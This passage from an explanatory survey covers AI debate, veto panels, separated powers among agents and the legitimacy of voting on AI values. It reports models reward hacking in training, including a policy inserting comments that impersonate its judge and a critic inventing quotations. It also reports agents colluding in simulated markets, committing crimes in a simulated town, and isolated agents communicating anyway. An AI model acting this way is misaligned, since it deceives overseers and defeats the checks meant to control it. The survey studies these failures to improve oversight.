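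To create room for improvement, the researchers instructed half the judges to hold the false general belief. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and left Claude Sonnet 4's almost unchanged. Among the copies of Claude with the false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. But the researchers had told judges both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A judge that kept its false belief may just have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about how models revise beliefs they acquired in training.

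Judges on panels conformed to one another, as models did in discussions. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Accuracy fell even on panels where two of the three judges were right, from 92.6% to 81.9%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, and those in the majority 5%. When the panels didn't need to agree, outnumbered judges who were right still gave in more often (25.8%) than outnumbered judges who were wrong (17.7%).

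Only panels of seven different judges became significantly more accurate after discussion, rising from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of panels of seven identical judges fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Judges on the diverse panels differed in both model and invented personal background, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy under any method.

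*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with an adviser that defends its own solution without a critic. Such an adviser is harder for debate to beat than one assigned a random answer, because it argues for what it believes.

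The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, so a judge who accepts everything scores badly. They also read samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem instead of summarizing what others said.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, adviser only | Judge checked, with critic |
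|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The two smallest changes are within the margin of error. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly relied on the critic's word. Five pairs are too few to show which of these conditions matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics problems and described the condition more simply,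 as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Debate helped mainly by leading judges to reject more wrong solutions. The successful judges' acceptance rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. Rebuttals after the first critique changed almost no verdicts, so for one-off verdicts on checkable problems, a developer could skip the debate and ask for one independent review. However, the theory of debate was meant for judges who can't check a whole solution even with help, and these experiments suggest that debate is unlikely to help a judge who doesn't check anything.

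### Training models through debate

A judge may evaluate ordinary answers well but do badly on answers from a model trained on that judge's verdicts. The model can learn to get high scores by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better, which is called *reward hacking*. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model judge provides the reward.

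The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. The policy began slightly worse than the judge at solving the competition-style math problems, but soon overtook it. Training worked as follows:

1. The policy, playing Alice, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, playing Bob, writes a critique.
3. The judge decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is right. Alice's reward is the share of votes for Alice, and Bob gets the rest, so a 6–2 verdict gives them 0.75 and 0.25.
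4. Training updates the policy in both roles.

The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a separate run that trained directly on them. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on new problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

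Debate thus closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, whereas without one it peaked and then fell while rewards kept rising. The judge's verdicts also continued to track the truth for much longer with a critic. A developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful than one that reaches it only briefly.

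Without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and the judge rewarded this. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With Bob present as the critic, Alice didn't develop this behavior, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

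However, debate didn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. In early runs, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long texts. The researchers stopped this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think critics will exploit judges unless developers restrict the critics. The limits also keep Bob from fully explaining a subtle error, which could be a serious drawback on problems that need more than 150 words.

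A prompt telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference. Bob was rewarded only when Alice lost, and by the end of training it rarely conceded. When the researchers weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal improved the weakened judge's verdicts, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. This fits the idea that weaker judges need more debate, but Alice's rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

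In another test, the researchers trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the right verdict. The original case for debate relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, but Bob had trouble proving errors to the judge even though it could often spot them.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on mathematics in a similar way in 2026. In that experiment, Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with spurious critiques, so the judge's verdicts got worse. The word limits may be one reason for the difference, since Kenton and colleagues saw the same problem before they introduced the limits. The models and problems also differed. Wells and colleagues used problems that their policy could mostly solve from the start, and limited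 how long it could reason.

It is also unclear whether Bob, the critic, needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by generating many outputs and keeping the best, found that critiques helped but that improving the critic added little. The question matters in practice because a fixed critic would be simpler and less likely to learn tricks.

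All of these tests used problems whose answers are easy to check, mostly in math and programming. Prover-estimator debate, the version in which Bob gives probabilities, seems harder to train. Guan and Hou report problems with its incentives in *When Debate Fails*, even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions.

### Mistakes that judges share

A preference for long critiques is a systematic error, and people make such errors too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 people to answer 48 difficult questions each, on law, surgery and translation into the invented language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knew it was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer.

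GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer unchecked. Doing research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though the increase was smaller than when they were right. Many took the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer" and concluded that the AI was right.

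The experiment didn't include a debate with several turns, and a critic might have supplied the contradicting evidence that participants failed to find. In a preliminary study with an older model, people who could question the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published method that had helped human judges do better than they would with a strong model that simply argues for its own answer. Carro and colleagues' experiment doesn't fill this gap because their adviser had to defend assigned statements.

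Such errors are more dangerous in debate than in an ordinary survey because debaters influence which question reaches the judge. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can steer an argument toward the judge's blind spots. He proposes juries as a partial remedy, but only where jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated. If jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

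Suppose each juror is right 60% of the time on most questions but 40% of the time on questions in a shared blind spot, and that jurors vote independently on each question. If 10% of debates end in the blind spot, a single judge is right 58% of the time and a jury of nine about 69%. If the debaters learn to end every debate there, the single judge is right 40% of the time and the jury only 27%. In this example, the jury is more accurate than a single judge only if fewer than half the debates end in the blind spot.

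Carro and colleagues' successful votes don't test this danger. They chose participants so that about half began with the true belief, which kept a common misconception from dominating the groups. Their debaters also argued for fixed statements and could not search for weaknesses in the judges. The trained critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments could, and they found that the judge favored long texts.

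In *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, Irving proposes changing the rules of debate instead. Suppose people are wrong about at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then overrule the human answers to any questions he chooses, up to a share ε of the total. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only with an argument that would survive any set of errors within that limit.

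For example, suppose Alice needs most of 99 papers to support a claim, and ε is 10%. Bob can overrule people's judgments of nine papers. If Alice cites 66 papers, 57 are left, which is a majority. If she cites 55, only 46 are left and she loses, even if people judged every paper correctly. Some true claims will fail, as in other protocols that require robust arguments.

It is hard to decide which questions to count. If ε is a share of all published papers, the 99 papers on one topic are so small a part of the total that Bob could overrule every judgment about them. Wei Dai raised a similar objection in reply to Irving's proposal. If people's error rate is measured on ordinary questions, it may be a poor guide to their error rate on the questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. People might misjudge only 1% of ordinary questions, but the debaters might bring up almost nothing except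 questions that people misjudge.

Developers can at least record which questions reach the judge after training. Irving suggests estimating the error rate by giving some questions more resources, such as teams of experts with more time. Doing this for a random sample of the final questions from real debates would reveal blind spots that expertise and time can correct, but not blind spots the experts share.

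## Vetoes and separated powers among AI agents

The judge's decision in a debate is final, so the procedure doesn't correct the judge's mistakes. Developers can instead divide authority among several agents. For example, one AI agent might manage a company's servers, while other agents have to approve its commands before they run. Each reviewer holds a *check*, the power to review or block another agent's decision.

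A check gives a single participant more power to stop an action than a majority vote does. In a majority vote among nine reviewers, one reviewer's vote changes the outcome only if the other eight are evenly split. A reviewer with a veto can stop a command that the other eight approve. Requiring unanimous approval gives every reviewer a veto.

### How many approvals to require

Suppose three reviewers each pass 10% of harmful commands and block 10% of harmless ones. The table shows how often the panel makes each mistake.

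| Approvals required | Harmful commands passed, independent errors | Harmless commands blocked, independent errors | Either mistake, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Two (majority) | 2.8% | 2.8% | 10% |
| Three (unanimity) | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10% |

If three reviewers make errors independently and must all approve a command, a harmful command passes only when all three miss the harm, but a harmless one is blocked whenever any of them objects. If they always make the same mistakes, requiring unanimity works no better than using one reviewer.

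The best rule depends on what each mistake costs. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, choose the number of approvals that minimizes

share of harmless actions blocked + κ × share of harmful actions passed

κ is the damage done by passing a harmful action divided by the damage done by blocking a harmless one, multiplied by the ratio of harmful to harmless actions. With the independent reviewers in the table, unanimity beats majority rule only if κ is above 9. If one command in 100 is harmful, unanimity is therefore better only when passing a harmful command does more than 891 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. This could be true of commands that can delete a customer database, but probably not of commands that restart a printer.

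Li and Hai tested the idea with 28 language models, which cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items with known answers. The items were factual claims, math solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai used half the items to estimate error rates and choose a threshold for each panel, and the other half to measure the loss. The panels had three to nine members, and κ ranged from 0.25 to 4.

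| Basis for the threshold | Average loss × 100 |
|---|---|
| Always a majority | 60.25 |
| Costs and error rates, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Costs, error rates and measured correlations | 50.77 |

A panel that rejected everything would score 100, so these panels were not very good under any rule. About 82% of the improvement came from accounting for costs, and the rest from measuring how the models' errors were related, so a developer can get most of the benefit without a detailed study of correlations. But a safety review may need a κ far above 4, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method works at such values.

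Correlated errors matter more if the correlation differs between harmful and harmless cases. Suppose the three reviewers always make the same mistakes on harmful commands but make independent mistakes on harmless ones. Majority rule and unanimity then both pass 10% of harmful commands, but unanimity blocks 27.1% of harmless ones and majority rule only 2.8%, so requiring unanimity blocks more harmless commands without stopping any more harmful ones. A 2–1 approval is also stronger evidence that a command is harmless than a 3–0 approval, because the reviewers never split over a harmful command. Li and Hai prove that unanimous approval can be a warning sign in less extreme cases too. But errors were, on average, about equally correlated on good and bad items among the openly available models from different families that they measured, so developers should test for this problem but not expect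 it everywhere.

### Separating rule-making, execution and judgment

Unlike an approval panel, whose members all do the same job, a *separation of powers* gives agents different jobs so that none of them controls a task from beginning to end. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects that existing systems let one agent plan a task, carry it out and evaluate the result. An agent with a bad plan then also decides whether the plan worked.

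*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a detailed alternative for agents that belong to different owners. The agents write rules as *smart contracts*, which are programs stored on a public blockchain (a shared record that anyone can read). Ordinary software then carries out the work within those rules, and humans judge disputes.

| Branch | What it may do | What it sees | Who or what can stop it |
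|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (rule-making) | Write the rules and budgets for particular tasks | Performance data, but not the internal state of a running task | An automatic constitutional check; the human panel |
| Software (execution) | Carry out tasks under those rules | The contract terms, but not the discussion behind them | An automatic freeze; the human panel |
| Humans (adjudication) | Freeze work, penalize owners and amend the constitution | The audit trail and voting record | Two thirds of the panel can penalize a member |

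A proposed rule needs at least five sponsors. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds and then rank all the proposals. The Copeland rule picks the winner if at least 60% of the agents take part. A program then compares the winner with a constitution that only humans can change. For example, the program rejects a proposal that exceeds its budget, no matter how many agents voted for it. Another program freezes a task if an agent departs too far from its usual behavior, and a human panel can lift the freeze. The agents decide what work to do, but can't change how the system evaluates them.

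The branches are less separate than they appear in the table. The same agents vote on the rules and then compete for the work those rules create. Ruan and Zhang also assume that the "clerk" agents, which organize the discussions and turn approved proposals into contracts, are trustworthy. They acknowledge that the system has no defense left if the human branch is compromised and most of the agents are hostile.

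AgentCity is also only a design so far. Ruan and Zhang plan experiments with up to 1,000 agents, but the April 2026 paper reports only small pilots with five agents. Ruan's working paper illustrates a similar design with an imagined international payment and has no experimental results.

A reliable checker can still reach the wrong verdict if it gets the wrong information. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), another proposal with three separate powers, points out that an agent can get a false approval by misdescribing its situation. Its design requires the facts that decide a case to come from a component other than the agent under review. For the server agent, this would mean reviewers read the list of affected files from the server itself.

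Giving reviewers more information doesn't always help. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), language models judged the same answer differently once they saw other agents' contributions, with some becoming more generous and others harsher. Reviewers should therefore probably see the evidence before they see anyone else's opinion of it.

### Enforced rules and written instructions

Experiments have tested parts of these designs, mainly whether enforcing a rule works better than stating it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in a simulated market in *Institutional AI* (2026). Two firms, each run by a language model, repeatedly chose how much to make of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they could collude by each taking over the market for one product.

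The researchers ran each of three conditions 90 times. In the first, the firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, their prompts banned it. In the third, one program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, and another imposed penalties from a published list. The penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, and then to temporary suspension from the market.

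| Condition | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban reduced collusion between two copies of Grok-4 Fast but increased it between two copies of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The firms received 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The power to punish was also limited. The system turned down 244 requests for suspension because the signs of collusion hadn't lasted long enough.

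The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The program that detected collusion and the researchers who scored it both relied on market concentration and how much each firm specialized. Firms could have learned to avoid those signs while colluding in other ways, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by 16%, which fits a real reduction in collusion, but the fines may account for some of that drop. Results also depend heavily on the details of the market. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing only a market's rules changed the prices, quantities and efficiency that language-model traders produced.

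Penalties can deter a self-interested agent if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied a case in which penalties failed. Ten agents, all run by a Grok model, lived in a simulated town where they could punch, threaten or rob one another and set fire to buildings. Over five runs, they committed 191 crimes without enforcement, and 267 and 260 under two systems that punished reported crimes. When software blocked criminal actions before they took effect, the agents attempted 37 crimes and completed none.

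At first, few agents reported crimes because they had to walk to a police station. The researchers then let them report from anywhere, but punished agents still typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. One agent with instructions in its profile to create conflict committed 86% of the crimes in that test.

The penalties were also too weak. By the researchers' rough calculation, an agent gained 80 points of influence by threatening someone and lost 210 if a report was proven. Victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, so even if every report led to a penalty, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the gain. Larger penalties might have deterred most agents, though perhaps not the one that treated being reported as more conflict.

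Blocking an action works regardless of what the agent wants, but someone has to specify in advance which actions to block. In one run that allowed a limited number of each crime, the agents made all the threats they were allowed and then started punching.

The effect of a block also depends on who operates it. In their last experiment, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organizations and let one of them, the host, run the system that approved actions and judged complaints. No crimes occurred when the host was honest. When it cheated, its own agents committed 71 crimes. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints about its agents and all 55 false reports against innocent agents.

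The alternative was a shared record that each organization checked for itself. An agent's action took effect only if every other organization accepted it, and no organization ruled on reports against its own agents. The same cheating then led to no crimes or false convictions in five runs.

This outcome follows from the rules, and the researchers, who helped design the record system, expected it. The comparison with the dishonest host is more useful because it shows how much damage a party can do when it judges its own case. However, only one organization cheated, so the experiment didn't test whether two could conspire against the third. The dishonest organization also never used its veto to obstruct the honest ones.

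### Branches with the same members

James Madison argued in 1788 that a government's branches restrain one another because the officials in each have their own ambitions to defend. Separate offices would achieve little if one person held them all, and a developer who assigns rule-making, execution and judgment to copies of one language model comes close to that.

Copies of a model can fail to check one another even when they aren't trying to cooperate, because they tend to make the same mistakes, as they do in majority votes. Giving reviewers different instructions may not make them much more varied. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared reviews of 60 scientific papers and found that AI reviews of the same paper were about 9% more similar than human reviews were. Similar wording is a reason to check whether the reviewers missed the same errors, though it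 doesn't prove that they did.

Recent tests found little sign of another possible problem, that reviewers favor agents built on their own model. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged whether AI reviewers had detected errors planted in papers. Any preference the judges had for reviewers from their own model family was too small to affect the results. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that a Claude judge favored Claude models by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale, after accounting for how generously each judge scored.

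Those judges had nothing to gain from their verdicts. Incentives may differ in a system where a review determines who gets work or money. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated scientific reviewing under such conditions and found that reviewers become competitors. Reviewers run by language models also showed in-group sabotage that a calculation of their payoffs didn't predict. Separate interests don't guarantee honest checking, because a reviewer may block good work to hold back a rival.

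Choosing models from different developers doesn't prevent collusion either. Without rules, pairs of different models in the simulated market colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, even though the firms couldn't communicate. Checkers might also find ways to communicate that their designers did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another.

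AgentCity flags agents for possible collusion when their rankings are suspiciously alike. This should catch a group that submits identical ballots on a long list of proposals. It would have more trouble with a group that agrees only on its first choice and ranks the rest at random. It would also flag honest agents if they ranked proposals alike without colluding, as copies of one model might.

The interests of the people behind the agents may be a better counterpart to Madison's ambitions. In the three-organization experiment, each organization had a reason to stop the others from harming its agents, whatever models they used. AgentCity similarly makes owners put down a deposit, which they can lose if their agents misbehave. When one company owns every agent, the branches all answer to the same owner, so they can still catch accidents but can't protect outsiders from the company.

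### Deadlock, delay and accountability

Every additional veto makes it easier to block an action. With 20 independent reviewers like the ones in the opening example, requiring unanimous approval would block 88% of harmless commands. A veto can itself be dangerous if, for example, it stops the server agent from installing an urgent security fix and leaves the servers exposed. Designers should therefore decide what happens while the reviewers disagree, rather than assume that doing nothing is safe.

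One solution is to require more approvals for actions that are harder to undo. The simulated market similarly required less evidence for a warning than for a suspension. AgentCity also limits how long a dispute can last by sending a failed task back to the agents for new rules at most three times.

Human checks take the most time. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, an automatic check freezes 1% of them, and five people must review each frozen action. That would require 500 individual judgments a day. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene. Overworked reviewers might approve everything and never use their veto. Automatic freezes can stop actions in an emergency without waiting for reviewers, but work frozen by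 mistake still has to wait for a person.

Dividing power can also make it unclear who is responsible. If three reviewers approve a harmful command, each can say they relied on the other two. A permanent record of who approved what helps only if somebody acts on it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues had agents sign every action but did not block or punish any, and the agents' town was no more stable than before.

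Designers also can't rely on the agents to defend the system. Under the dishonest host, honest agents filed more complaints on the second day than on the first, although the host upheld none. They could have proposed removing the cheating organization's agents, but none did. Reporting a crime was risky because offenders later attacked agents who had reported them.

AgentCity makes human owners pay for their agents' misconduct. This gives owners a reason to supervise their agents, but an owner willing to lose the deposit can continue the abuse until the system detects it and freezes the agents. Whether anyone can intervene depends on where the agents operate. As Reid and colleagues explain, a single organization can control all the agents in its own system, while organizations that share a platform have to agree on common rules. No central authority governs agents on the open internet, so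 there may be nobody who can veto what they do there.

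## Who gets a vote, and why the losers should accept the result

In the earlier example about beef recipes, 51 of the 100 people advising a developer wanted the chatbot to suggest plant-based alternatives, and 49 wanted it not to. If the developer follows the majority, the other 49 can check the count but may still ask why they should accept the result. They may also ask why these 100 people had a vote when ranchers abroad, people not yet born and the cows did not.

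A decision is *legitimate* if the people subject to it have good reason to accept it even when they think it is wrong. People may go along with a decision only because they can't avoid it, so acceptance alone doesn't make a decision legitimate.

### The argument from fair procedure

The usual argument that a vote can make a decision legitimate has four steps:

1. People disagree about values, and many of these disagreements would remain even if everyone were well informed and reasonable.
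2. Nobody's values have authority over anyone else's.
3. A fair procedure gives everyone a say without favoring anyone's values.
4. The losers therefore have good reason to accept its result.

Step 1 is true of the beef question, but not of whether two medicines are safe together, or of a demand that a chatbot insult an ethnic group. Someone has to decide which disagreements are reasonable, and people disagree about that too. Accepting step 1 doesn't justify current training methods either. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail to make controversial outputs politically legitimate where people reasonably disagree.

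The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applied step 2 to programmers, who "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". His argument is most convincing for systems that people can't avoid. A company that sells one chatbot among many can reasonably decide how it behaves, as a newspaper's owner decides what to print. The company would have a weaker claim to decide how a system that filters job applications behaves, because the applicants didn't choose it. Step 2 also counts against majorities. If no person's values have authority over another's, 51 people's values don't automatically have authority over those of 49, so only the fairness of the procedure could give the result authority.

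The problem with step 3 is that more than one procedure is fair. In the 55/45 profile, majority rule picks A and the Borda count picks B, though both treat all annotators equally. Whoever loses under one rule can say they would have won under the other.

The argument also works only for matters that the group is entitled to decide. Even a fair vote to take someone's kidney wouldn't give that person a reason to hand it over. A voting rule can't determine which matters a group is entitled to decide.

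### Choices that come before the vote

Seth Baum (2020) extends the objection to step 3 in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Before an AI system can follow society's values, its designers must decide whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what those views are (*measurement*) and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that can travel faster or save energy. One study found that energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. If the car learns from its passengers, they have standing, but the people who suffer from the pollution don't. The result also depends on how the car measures people's values. Some environmentalists drive fast, so a car that learns by observing them will speed, while one that asks them how it should drive will save energy.

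Measurements of the same value can differ enormously. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present. The annual discount rates they found ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a harm in 50 years counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today, while at an infinite rate it doesn't count at all. Some of the variation arises because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to how the studies measured the rates.

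Yudkowsky and others have proposed using the values people would hold if they knew more and thought longer. Baum doubts that this reliably improves the result. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully to the view that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Designers would also have to decide whether to imagine people thinking alone or in groups, and when that thinking should stop.

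Aggregating people's views involves more than choosing a voting rule. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its users, so those who talked to it most had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade for anything. If one person would never allow heavy pollution and another would never restrict driving, any rule that weighs these values against each other misrepresents both people.

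Designers can't leave these choices to the procedure, because someone has to set it up first. Baum points out that women in the United States first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. Gabriel (2020) likewise concludes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that social choice seems unable to settle these questions. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that aggregating people's views only moves the moral commitments, often to where they are harder to see.

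Seth Baum concludes that fairness provides only weak support for social choice, since it can at most reduce how far designers impose their own views. But that reduction may matter a lot. A designer who chooses a panel and a rule before seeing any votes has less control over the answer than one who writes the answer directly. Women's suffrage also shows that a procedure that began unfairly can later admit people it excluded. A fair procedure therefore still gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but a weaker one that depends partly on whether they can challenge how the vote was set up.

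### Those who cannot vote

Future people can't answer a survey, so someone must vote as their proxy. Suppose the beef vote had gone 51 to 49 in favor of keeping quiet. Three extra seats for future people, whose proxies want less warming, would reverse it, so whoever sets the number of seats decides the result. Allocating seats by population wouldn't help, because future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive.

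Animals raise the same problem, and their preferences are much harder to know. Baum imagines farm robots that learn their values only from people. These robots could continue the abuse of livestock, or make it worse if managers' priorities replaced the empathy of farmhands. Researchers can observe a cow's behavior or scan its brain, but turning the results into a vote requires sweeping assumptions. A proxy's vote is therefore closer to a moral judgment about cows than to an expression of what cows want. It would be more honest to present it as a moral judgment, for example as a rule that farm robots may not cause severe suffering.

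About a quarter of people are under 15, and while parents may speak for them on many questions, young people differ from their elders on some. If AI systems were ever given votes, anyone who could afford to make enough copies could win every vote. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people might also try to bias a result by changing who belongs to society, even through fertility policy or genocide.

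People other than users could vote, but nobody asks them. For example, a survey may include a user who wants to know how to make poisonous gas but not the neighbors who might breathe it. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) counts everyone affected by a system as a stakeholder, which often includes the general public.

This definition determines who has a claim, but not how much each claim should count. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk based on the work of the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. The neighbors' claims would then count for more than those of people who merely find the question distasteful. This conflicts with giving everyone an equal vote, and it requires someone to judge how strong each claim is. Bachmann and colleagues also doubt that equal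 treatment is always the right test, and add that a system could pass it by ignoring everyone. They suggest also testing whether anyone gets a worse outcome because they stated their preferences, which could happen if the system used that information against them.

### Majorities that would harm a minority

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice a form of discrimination, a system trained on their judgments will almost certainly cause harm. They suggest choosing annotators from the people most at risk, who also tend to know more about the harm, or giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly. For example, copyright holders could have a veto over a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, even if most users would enjoy it.

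Ordinary evaluations can miss such harm because they average over people. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 91 test prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement among affected groups or missing information. Four models handled the problem properly in only 13.7% of 364 responses, and partly in another 13.5%. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

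In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask how much consent a policy needs. Their rules determine which options society should permit, so several may pass, or none. Each person rates the options and says which are acceptable. The paper gives three reasons to reject an option: too few people accept it, it harms a minority disproportionately, or a clearly better option exists.

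Their preferred rule adapts the proportional veto core. A group blocks an option if all its members find it unacceptable and

size of the group / number of people who accept the option > 1 − share of options that the whole group prefers to it

Suppose 70 people accept a policy and 30 do not, and all 30 prefer six of ten possible policies to it. The 30 can block the policy because the ratio of their number to the number who accept it is 30/70, or 0.43, which exceeds 0.4, the share of policies they do not all prefer to it. An ordinary proportional veto would divide by all 100 people, giving 0.3, so they couldn't block it. If 51 of the 100 people find a policy unacceptable, the ratio is above 1, so they can always block it. The rule therefore protects minorities and requires at least half of the people to accept an option.

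Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets, including 319 questions from OpenAI's survey. The table shows how many of these questions each rule failed on.

| Rule | Passed an option that a proportional veto would block | Passed an option that fewer than half accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At least half must accept | 50 | 0 |
| Proportional veto | 0 | 52 |
| Preferred rule | 0 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the definitions of the rules. The useful findings are the 50 and the 52, which show that each protection, used alone, fails on about one question in six. In another dataset, on who should receive a kidney, majority acceptance failed to protect a minority in 37 of 60 cases. The survey figures depend on weak consent, though, because participants could flag a response as unacceptable but didn't have to. Dong and colleagues also assume that people answer honestly, but someone can help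 block more options by calling more of them unacceptable.

For 175 of the 319 questions, at least one response was acceptable to everyone. Dong and colleagues argue that responses some people reject shouldn't pass in such cases, and they add a step to the rule to exclude those responses. In the beef example, if people accept statements they rate 3 or higher, only *Respect* remains, which leaves almost everything undecided.

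A veto based on numbers also gives the same power to a minority that fears harm as to one that wants to cause it. If 30% of people object to a chatbot treating a religious group with respect, they can block a policy as easily as a religious group of that size could. Protecting minorities therefore also requires limits based on what a policy does to people. In an essay published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel argues that where norms of justice apply to an AI system, the system must support citizens' rights and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

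### Who writes the questions

People who control the agenda can often get the result they want without controlling any votes. As in the earlier examples, adding an answer that nobody wants or changing the order of comparisons can change the winner. A developer can also leave out an option. In the beef case, letting each user choose a setting might satisfy most of the 100 people, but they can't vote for it if it isn't on the list.

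The larger question is which decisions are put to a vote. Bachmann and colleagues list the points at which a group could have a say: whether to build a system for a given purpose, the choice of data, labels, design and training goals, the system's release, and its behavior in use. By the time developers ask the public how a chatbot should answer, they have usually made most of the earlier decisions.

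For a system that filters job applications, Bachmann and colleagues propose that the affected groups agree in advance on how much bias they would tolerate. Each group could name the largest gap it would accept between men's and women's rejection rates, and the median answer would become the limit, so that one extreme answer would have little effect. The developer could release the system only if it met the limit, and would need new permission to use it for something else.

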